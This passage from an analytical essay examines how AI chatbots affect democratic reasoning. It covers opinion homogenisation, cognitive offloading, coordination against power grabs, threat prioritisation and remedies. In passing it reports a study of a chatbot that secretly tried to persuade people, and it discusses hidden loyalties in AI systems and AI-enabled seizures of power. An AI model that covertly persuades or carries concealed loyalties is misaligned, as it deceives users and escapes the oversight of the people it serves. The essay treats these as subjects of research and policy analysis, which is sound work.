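Homogenisation and reinforcement can occur together because they can affect different parts of the same opinion. Suppose a tenant who supports rent control and a landlord who opposes it both ask the same chatbot to help them write to the newspaper. Both letters describe the issue as a trade-off between affordable rents and new construction, give three reasons and acknowledge the other side in the second paragraph. Neither mentions public housing, because the chatbot didn't suggest it. Yet each letter argues firmly for its writer's original position. The chatbot has made the two writers' framing and style more alike, while making each writer more certain of being right.

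The shared part comes from the model's training, which is the same for every user, and the diverging part comes from what each user tells the model. Researchers would find convergence if they compared only the texts and polarisation if they asked only about rent control. To test for both, they would need to measure the range of arguments and the distance between opinions in the same people.

Homogenisation and fragmentation do conflict if homogenisation also pulls opinions together, as the co-writing experiment suggests it can. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) judge that feedback loops between people and AI already cause homogenisation, but that fragmentation may happen later. This fits the experiments so far, in which shared wording is well documented and ordinary chatbots have brought choices closer together.

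### Practising judgement less

Cognitive offloading means using a tool to do mental work. A voter who asks a chatbot which of two transport plans is better saves time, but may not be able to explain the choice. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) applies the idea to beliefs that people hold mainly because an AI system endorsed them. It distinguishes users who weigh the reasons an AI offers from those who accept its conclusion without weighing them.

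A search engine used to return several documents for the reader to compare, but a chatbot gives one fluent answer. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that this produces "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

Much of the evidence is correlational. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses work by Gerlich, who found that frequent users of AI tools did worse on measures of critical thinking. But people who find critical thinking hard may also turn to AI more often.

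Experiments in education come closer to showing cause and effect. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students to practise maths with their usual materials, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the hints scored about the same as that group.

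*Cognitive Ease at a Cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) tested a task closer to judging a policy than solving an equation is. 91 university students researched the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen, using either ChatGPT or a search engine, and then made a recommendation. The ChatGPT users found the work easier but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. The study shows that they reasoned less on this occasion, not that they had become worse at reasoning.

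*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns of lost skills but also notes that nobody can master every subject, so everyone depends on other people's expertise. Most voters have always taken shortcuts, such as following a party, a union or a well-informed friend. Chatbots may replace these shortcuts rather than careful study. In the experiment that Page cites, people learned about as much from AI as from an internet search. Leaving the thinking to a chatbot is probably most harmful to people who would otherwise have worked through the issue themselves, and least harmful to those who would have ignored it.

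### Chatbots that correct beliefs and help people agree

The same technology can make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. Belief changed very little in a control group that discussed an unrelated subject. Believers may have seemed impossible to persuade with facts because they had never met anyone who knew enough to answer their particular evidence.

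AI can also help groups reach agreement. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a divisive question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. Members criticised the statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

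Chatbots may even improve relations between parties. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers had Democrats question a chatbot playing a typical Republican about environmental policy for five minutes, while a comparison group debated whether cats or dogs are better. The paper reports that the conversations with the simulated Republican reduced animosity. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a similar benefit from chatbots whose opinions didn't match their supposed party. One possible reason, based on a finding cited in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), is that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and so resist opposing views less, though that trust would help a dishonest chatbot just as much.

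These studies are as rigorous as the worrying ones, and the conspiracy experiment followed people for longer than most. But the researchers designed their chatbots to correct false beliefs, mediate disagreements or represent the other side. An ordinary chatbot does these things only if its developer builds it that way or the user asks, and the people who most need to hear an opposing view may be the least likely to ask.

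### Filter bubbles and the rational citizen

In the 2010s many people feared that social media algorithms would enclose everyone in a filter bubble of agreeable views, but this fear turned out to be exaggerated. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that the algorithms had little effect compared with people's own choices, and that people met more political variety online than among their friends and neighbours. In a 2023 study of more than 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts people saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 American election. The change had no measurable effect on polarisation.

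Chatbots differ from feeds because they answer a user's particular doubts and can remember them. This is a reason to test them separately, but it doesn't show that they will have larger effects. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that reinforcement would become a problem for society only if chatbots replaced sources that exposed people to disagreement, if memory became widespread, and if companies gained more from keeping users than from correcting them. The first condition is far from met, since 65% of Americans never get news from chatbots.

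In *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that people mostly form political views within families, churches, unions and parties, and take part in politics because they belong to a group or care about a cause. Much research on AI and democracy, they say, instead imagines well-informed individuals who reason their way to an opinion. They mainly criticise the hope that AI can improve democracy through better discussion, including work like the Habermas Machine. But their objection also applies to the fear that chatbots will ruin citizens' independent judgement, since few citizens ever formed their views independently.

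One example is the American debate over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and donors' families with conflicting interests argued for ten years before reaching a compromise that most could accept. A chatbot could have drafted a similar compromise in a minute, but the participants would not have developed the relationships that made them willing to accept it.

Farrell and Han are right that a fall in individual reasoning would not by itself show that democracy had suffered. Their argument also points to a danger that most experiments miss, which is that chatbots could replace some of the conversations that hold groups together. Someone who used to ask a colleague or a union representative about a new law may get a better answer from a chatbot, but the group loses one of those conversations.

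### The missing long-term studies

Nearly all the experiments lasted minutes or hours, while the feared effects would build up over years. The eight-week study by Velez and colleagues is among the longest, but it tested a chatbot that secretly tried to persuade people. Nobody appears to have followed people for several years to see how ordinary chatbot use affects their political views.

Researchers could give several thousand volunteers the same chatbot for two years, randomly varying whether it remembers past conversations and whether it regularly offers opposing arguments. Every few months, they would ask participants about their opinions and how often they still discuss politics with other people. They would also test the range of arguments participants can give and how well they judge an unfamiliar issue without AI. A group without any AI would be hard to keep, because 59% of American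 adults say they often see AI summaries in search results. Volunteers also drop out. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of AI-assisted political argument, only 350 of 527 participants completed the second of two sessions.

Teenagers and first-time voters are the most important group to study because they use chatbots most and have the fewest existing political habits. A two-year study starting in January 2027 would cover the next American presidential election but report its full results only after the vote.

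## How the threats interact and which to address first

Changes in how citizens learn about politics would matter more if they also made it easier for someone to seize power. People often argue that a public unable to agree on the facts can't defend itself. If that is right, money spent on local news also helps to prevent coups, and it is a mistake to rank capture and degradation as if they were unrelated.

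### Does degradation help people seize power?

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler has reason to respect limits on power if enough people would resist together when those limits were broken. Resisting alone is dangerous and achieves little, so each person needs some idea of what others will do. *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability* (Ingham, 2025) explains that joint resistance requires something close to common knowledge. People must know that the ruler broke the rules, know that others know it, and expect those others to count on them too.

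Suppose a president illegally postpones an election. In the capital, 500,000 people would protest if they believed he had broken the law and expected the protest to succeed, which takes a crowd of 300,000. If 80% of them believe he broke the law, and they all know this, that 80% expect a crowd of 400,000 and go. Now suppose that after a week of conflicting videos, the same 80% still believe it, but each guesses that only half of the others do. They expect 250,000 people and stay at home, so the protest fails although nobody has changed their mind about the president.

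AI could distort these guesses. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris was an AI fake. The crowd was real (Atlantic Council, 2024). Thousands of people had seen it, and journalists had photographed it. A protest in a small town has fewer witnesses, so a similar claim would be harder to refute. Fake accounts could make the president's opponents seem fewer than they are. News from a chatbot is also poor evidence of what other people know. Someone who watches the evening news can assume that many neighbours saw the same report, but doesn't know what answers the neighbours got from their chatbots.

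This has limits. *Don't Panic Yet* points out that when Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, people quickly accepted that it had happened, because they trusted journalists on the matter and the reports agreed. Tanks outside a parliament would probably become common knowledge just as quickly, however much slop was online.

Democratic backsliding is easier to hide. Ingham quotes the political scientist James Fearon, who describes elected rulers undermining democracy in steps "too small to provide a clear signal that rebellion is called for". For example, a prosecutor might charge an opposition politician with fraud. Few citizens can check the evidence that would show whether this is an abuse, so some protest and others don't. Each side may then conclude that the other doesn't care about the rules, and be less willing to count on it when a clearer abuse comes. Confusion can also turn people against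 a legitimate government, as it did on 6 January 2021, when Trump supporters who believed the election was stolen stormed the US Capitol.

Citizens don't have to study constitutional law to avoid this. Ingham notes that they can reasonably infer that an action is legal if the people who would normally object to it stay quiet. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people who punish wrongdoing without a central enforcer need a shared standard of what deserves punishment, and an institution that can state it clearly and openly. A court that both sides trusted could still state that standard amid a flood of AI content. A few trusted courts, journalists and election officials may therefore protect democracy more than generally improving the quality of what people read.

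### Voters who know but don't punish

The coordination argument also assumes that enough citizens would defend democracy if they had the facts. Graham and Svolik (2020) tested this in *Democracy in America?* by asking 1,691 American voters to choose repeatedly between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in party, policies, age and other features. In some pairs, one candidate also supported something undemocratic, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party. In an earlier survey, the great majority of participants had correctly identified such practices as undemocratic.

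Supporting one of these practices reduced a candidate's vote share from 50% to 38.3%. In contests that resembled real ones, with the usual combinations of party and policy, the penalty was only 3.5 percentage points. Only about 13% of participants were willing to vote for the other party's candidate because their own party's candidate supported such a practice. Voters punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely.

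Graham and Svolik explain this with a model. With a single policy issue, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate is:

satisfaction = −a × (voter's preferred policy − candidate's policy)² − d × M

Here a is how much the voter cares about policy, d is how much the voter cares about democracy, and M is 1 for an undemocratic candidate and 0 for a democratic one. Some voters would choose the democratic candidate whichever of the two that was. They occupy a band on the policy scale whose width is d / (a × the distance between the candidates' policies). If d is 2, a is 8 and the candidates are 0.4 apart, the band is 0.625 wide. If the candidates move to 0.8 apart, it shrinks to about 0.31. Fewer voters then punish undemocratic conduct, although everyone values democracy as much as before.

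Evidence from a real election supported the result. The day before a 2017 special election for Montana's seat in the US House, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Voters punished the candidate by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

Missing information is therefore not the main reason voters tolerate undemocratic politicians, which weakens the claim that degradation leads to capture. But information can still decide a close race. If everyone heard about a candidate's undemocratic proposal and the penalty was 3.5 points, a candidate heading for 52% would fall to 48.5% and lose. If half the voters dismissed the report as fake, the penalty might be 1.75 points, and the candidate would win with 50.25%. The experiment, run in 2018, tested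 fairly small violations by invented politicians, so more voters might abandon a leader who cancelled an election.

Economic trouble could make voters even more tolerant of undemocratic leaders. In an experiment by Erik Nisbet and Chloe Mortenson with more than 600 US residents, support for democratic principles fell substantially when economic hardship was at stake (Northwestern University, 2026). If AI puts many people out of work, they may become more willing to accept an undemocratic leader who promises them an income, while their bargaining power is shrinking.

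Voters' beliefs about each other may matter more than their knowledge of a politician. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz and colleagues (2023) found that American partisans were more willing to break democratic norms the more they thought the other side would, and that they greatly overestimated the other side's willingness. In two experiments with 2,543 and 1,848 people, participants who were shown how committed their opponents really were to democratic norms became more committed themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke those norms. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke replicated the result in Germany (*Replication*, 2025). On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert democratic norms was 0.25 without the correction and 0.19 with it.

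AI-made content could make voters think their opponents are less committed to democracy than they are. A fake video of opponents planning to rig an election, for example, might make viewers think their own party should cheat first. This seems the most plausible way for degradation to help capture, because it could work even if voters know what their own leaders are doing. However, nobody appears to have measured how much AI content changes these beliefs.

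Degradation could also give a leader an excuse to take more power. Schroeder and colleagues warn that coordinated efforts to spread doubt may in extreme cases invite "emergency" rule, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that unreliable communication can obstruct the response to a pandemic or a military crisis. Badly explained government decisions may also wear citizens down. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a cycle in which people give up on opaque automated offices, which then become even less accountable because fewer people challenge them. This cycle can be broken, as it was in the Netherlands, where campaigners organised against SyRI, a system that combined government data to look for welfare fraud, and a court stopped it in 2020.

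All of these routes matter most while a ruler still needs people to cooperate. A leader whose robots could clear the streets would have much less reason to care whether protesters could coordinate.

### Does capture damage public reasoning?

The evidence that capture leads to degradation is older and stronger. Fearon lists buying or quietly threatening media outlets among the usual steps from democracy to dictatorship, along with packing electoral commissions. A ruler has an obvious motive, because informed citizens are harder to control.

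Government control over courts and public media doesn't always keep a ruling party in power. In Poland, that control grew from 2015, according to PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?*, but elections remained competitive, and the governing party lost power after the 2023 election. Poland still had large private broadcasters and newspapers, so the government controlled only part of what voters heard.

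A government that pressured the main chatbot companies could influence private answers as well as public broadcasts, and journalists would find the influence on private answers harder to notice. It could also hinder research by withholding records. Outside experts already struggle to study ICE's targeting software or the share of fake content in social media feeds, because the organisations that hold the data don't release it.

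Schroeder and colleagues suggest that when AI-written posts fill people's feeds, readers may rely more on follower counts, fame and official verification badges, so ordinary people would get less attention. Whoever issues the badges would then have some influence over who gets heard. The change could also be good if readers returned to professional journalists and those journalists remained independent.

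The capture of institutions and the degradation of public reasoning can reinforce each other, but capture seems to contribute more to degradation than the reverse. A ruler who controls the courts and broadcasters can deliberately damage public reasoning, while a confused public only makes it easier for someone to take power.

### The threats compared

The table compares the main threats as they stand in December 2026. The entries are judgements, and a single threat can take several forms.

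| Threat | Actor | Intent | AI needed | Speed | Visibility | Reversibility | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power by a small group | Head of government, executive or officers | Deliberate | Mostly stronger systems than armies use now | Days, after long preparation | Low until the seizure | Very low | Weak; AI break-ins, but no AI-enabled coup |
| Loss of citizens' leverage | Competing firms and states | Mostly none | AI that can replace most workers | Years or decades | Low | Very low once complete | Indirect; oil states and economic models |
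| Automated executive control | Elected leader | Usually deliberate | Current systems for some tasks | Years | Low without records | Falls as staff and skills disappear | Moderate for policing in China, limited elsewhere |
| Company influence | Developers and investors | Deliberate, except for some model defaults | Current systems | Years | High for spending, low for defaults | Fairly high while suppliers compete | Strong for spending, weak for its effects |
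| Persuasion, fake media and swarms | Campaigns, states and companies | Deliberate | Current systems | Weeks or months | Low for swarms and slanted chatbots | High for most single campaigns | Strong in experiments, weak in elections |
| Cheap AI content | Many unconnected creators | Mostly profit | Current systems | Years | High overall, low for each fake | Moderate, lower where newspapers close | Strong for volume, weak for political harm |
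| Mass submissions | Citizens and organised campaigns | Mixed | Current systems | Months | High for staff | High if services adapt | Moderate; 84 cases, uncertain causes |
| Reliance on chatbots | Users and developers | Mostly none | Current systems | Years | Low | Unknown | Moderate for short-term effects, almost none for long-term ones |

The best-documented threats are mostly reversible. For example, a council can redesign its complaints form. But by the time anyone observes an irreversible loss of power, it is too late to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society vulnerable.

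The amount of evidence is also a poor guide to the amount of harm, because researchers can count AI-written web pages far more easily than they can measure whether citizens still respond well to an emergency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends judging information disorder by its effect on coordination and response, rather than by the volume of synthetic content alone.

### Four answers to what should come first

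The case for putting capture first comes mainly from Forethought, 80,000 Hours and the LessWrong essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*. Voters can remove a liar at the next election, but they may never get rid of a ruler whose army no longer needs them. Far fewer people work on preventing capture than study misinformation, so an extra researcher may achieve more there. Some of the work also has a deadline, since an army has to decide whom its robots obey before it buys thousands of them.

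The best reply to putting irreversible threats first is that irreversibility makes a loss larger but is no evidence that it will happen. By the same reasoning, any sufficiently terrible possibility could come first, however remote. Meanwhile, elected leaders are weakening democracies without advanced AI. Lazar and Cuéllar note in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2024 and only 19 more democratic. This is a good reason not to devote all resources to preventing coups by robot armies, but a weaker reason to put off precautions that need few resources and would be hard to add later, such as rules on military command.

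Others would start with degradation because it is already happening. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* makes part of this case by contrasting harms that current AI can cause with harms that require much stronger systems. Yang and colleagues describe the threat to humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well, an ability that every other defence relies on. For example, legislators who can't find out what military AI does can't write good rules for it.

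Some of the loss may also stay hidden for years. In 2026, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar published a model in which AI erodes a society's shared stock of knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) rejects the popular claim that the model proves AI will destroy human knowledge, but takes the risk seriously because a study of today's productivity would miss the erosion.

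However, there is little evidence that AI has yet disabled any of democracy's other defences. The voters in Graham and Svolik's experiment mostly understood what they were tolerating. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, who were good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. Campaigns that teach people to doubt what they see could therefore make it harder for them to agree that a real abuse has happened. Work on degradation deserves more priority where it protects a particular safeguard, such as local reporting or benefit appeals, than where it only reduces the amount of slop.

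A third group thinks AI takes attention away from more serious problems. Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet*, and more briefly in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, that voter disenfranchisement, intimidation of election officials, attacks on journalists and state oppression are more pressing. The Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* points out that many of the most important media moments of 2024 were real events that people watched live. The New Republic quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, calling that year's focus on deepfakes "a distraction".

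Simon and Altay are right about most election deepfakes so far, but AI can worsen the problems they would put first. The activists who overwhelmed Maricopa County's election staff with records requests after 2020 could now use AI to word each request differently in seconds. AI can also produce threats against officials or help a state find protesters. And evidence about election content in 2024 is little help in judging whether a general could misuse an automated army in 2035. Simon and Altay's priorities make most sense as a guide to what needs protecting, whatever tools the attackers use.

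In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations had to change how they worked before they could make full use of them. They expect similarly slow adoption of AI to give societies time to adapt. They would rather build resilience, meaning the ability to limit and recover from many kinds of harm, than base policy on one forecast of superintelligence. They also warn that restricting AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

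The main objection is that a seizure of power doesn't have to wait for the whole economy to adopt AI, since adoption by one army or one president's office might be enough. Adoption can also be fast where there are few obstacles, as when American campaigns took up AI-made ads on a large scale within one election cycle. General resilience is still useful whether change is fast or slow, but focusing on it may lead a society to neglect precautions against a sudden loss that permanently removes its ability to recover.

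### How assumptions change the order

80,000 Hours compares problems by asking how large they are, how neglected they are and how much extra work would help. A simple version of such a comparison is:

priority = probability × size of the loss × share of the loss that extra work would prevent

The table applies this to $100 million of extra work against each kind of damage. It measures losses in years of working democracy, so government that works 10% worse for 50 years counts as five lost years. All the inputs are invented.

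| | If capture lasts for centuries | If capture lasts for decades |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of capture | 5% | 2% |
| Years lost to capture | 1,000 | 40 |
| Share prevented by $100 million | 1% | 1% |
| **Years saved by work on capture** | **0.5** | **0.008** |
| Probability of serious degradation | 80% | 80% |
| Years lost to degradation | 5 | 10 |
| Share prevented by $100 million | 5% | 5% |
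| **Years saved by work on degradation** | **0.2** | **0.4** |

With the inputs in the left column, work on capture saves two and a half times as many years as work on degradation, but with those in the right column, work on degradation saves 50 times as many as work on capture.

The duration of capture matters most. If it were 40 years instead of 1,000 and the other figures stayed the same, the value of work on capture would drop to 0.02 years, far below the 0.2 for degradation. Lowering only the probability of capture to 2% would produce a tie. Doubling only the harm from degradation would leave capture slightly ahead. The probability of degradation hardly matters, because it is already 80% and can't rise above 100%.

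People who disagree about priorities may agree about everything happening in 2026. They may differ over whether a future dictatorship could last for centuries, which depends on whether AI would let it function without its people's cooperation, or over whether anyone knows how to prevent a coup. If spending $100 million prevented only 0.1% of the loss from capture, addressing degradation would come first in the left column too.

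The calculation also treats the two kinds of damage as unrelated. Suppose that serious degradation raises the chance of capture by one percentage point. With the left column's figures, that adds 1% of 1,000 years, or ten years, to the five years lost directly to degradation. Work on degradation then saves 0.8 × 15 × 0.05, or 0.6 years, and moves ahead of work on capture. Someone who most fears a permanent dictatorship could therefore have good reason to fund courts and newspapers first. That depends on how much degradation raises the chance of capture, which nobody has measured, so research on this question could be more useful than another estimate of how likely a coup is.

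Even someone who is fairly confident about which problem is worse has reason to spend some money on both. The first few researchers on a neglected problem often find the easiest improvements, and later ones achieve less.

### When one remedy makes another threat worse

Identity checks would make it much harder to run 1,000 fake accounts or send letters in other people's names. But a database that links every post to a real name would help a government find protest organisers, as facial recognition seems to do in China. A safer system would confirm that a user is one real person without telling the platform or the state which person. Whoever issues the credentials could still refuse them to critics. Anonymous posting should remain possible where the state is a greater danger than bots.

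Governments could keep the most dangerous AI away from criminals and foreign spies by merging the leading projects into one closely guarded programme. Whoever ran the programme would then have the exclusive access that Forethought considers a main risk factor for a coup. Forethought proposes giving more officials and auditors access, but each additional person could leak or steal a model. The choice depends partly on which threat is more immediate. Central control is a greater concern in a country whose president is already ignoring the courts than in one with strong courts and a serious problem with stolen models.

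Open models free newspapers and small countries from dependence on a supplier, but they also remove the limits a supplier could place on propagandists and police forces. Once a model is published, nobody can recall the copies. One compromise is to publish most models but hold back the few whose abilities would help attackers much more than defenders, and to have someone other than the developer review those decisions.

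Rules about content can protect the people already in power. For example, a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe might appear a week before an election. If the law lets the electoral commission remove deepfakes within a day, a commission appointed by the government could remove the recording, and a court might not restore it until after the vote. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, who writes for the organisation The Future of Free Speech, warns that election rules driven by fear of AI could restrict legitimate expression. If a disputed recording turns out to be genuine, a label saying that the government disputes it does less damage than removal. Removal makes more sense for a few clear cases, such as a message that gives voters the wrong election date.

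### Measures that help against several threats

Elections are easier to defend when everyone can check the result. Officials can count paper ballots in front of observers from every party, post the totals at each polling station and audit a random sample. A fake video of ballot stuffing is then easier to refute, and a losing president can't easily invent a different result. Just as important, each party's supporters know that their opponents have seen the same count, and resistance to a power grab depends on that kind of common knowledge.

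Judges, inspectors, journalists, election officials and employees of AI companies also need protection from dismissal and threats, because they can raise the alarm and citizens may judge an action partly by who objects to it. Protecting them would help against democratic backsliding, hidden loyalties in AI systems and unsafe conduct by developers, as well as several of the dangers that Simon and Altay put first. A leader could try to weaken these protections, so they are safest where no single person can remove them.

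Detailed records of AI decisions would help the worker who lost her disability benefit. They would also let a legislature compare decisions before and after an agency changed supplier, to see whether the new model's defaults had altered policy. Investigators could use them to check whether military AI treated one official's orders differently from everyone else's. Records can't reveal a loyalty that has never affected a decision, so armies would still need to test models before using them.

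Parties and public broadcasters could also correct voters' beliefs about how committed their opponents are to democracy. In a test with 32,059 people, the correction that Braley and colleagues designed reduced antidemocratic attitudes more than any other finalist, according to Braley's own account. It took only seven questions with feedback, so it would be cheap to repeat. It works only if the opponents are more committed to democracy than people think. Reassuring voters about a party whose leaders were planning to ignore an election would be dangerous.

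Government agencies could use AI to help people comment on draft rules as well as to sort the comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies publish plain explanations of draft rules and offer an AI tool that helps people turn their concerns into useful comments. This could help a night-shift nurse compete with a company's lawyers, and staff could process structured comments more easily. The tool's designers would somewhat influence what people said, so the proposal still allows free-form comments.

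Better comments achieve little if officials can ignore them. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that public participation in AI governance has become very good at recording what communities want, but that these records don't limit what institutions do. Agencies could be required to answer each main objection in writing, and courts could send back a rule if an agency didn't. People would then have more reason to take part, and officials who wanted to ignore them would have to do so openly.

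None of these measures determines who commands an army's robots or who can secretly use a company's strongest model. Even a country that puts most of its money into courts, elections and news needs separate rules and specialists for those questions. Much of that work is writing contracts, laws and command procedures. This costs little compared with the systems they govern, but it is much harder once one person controls those systems.
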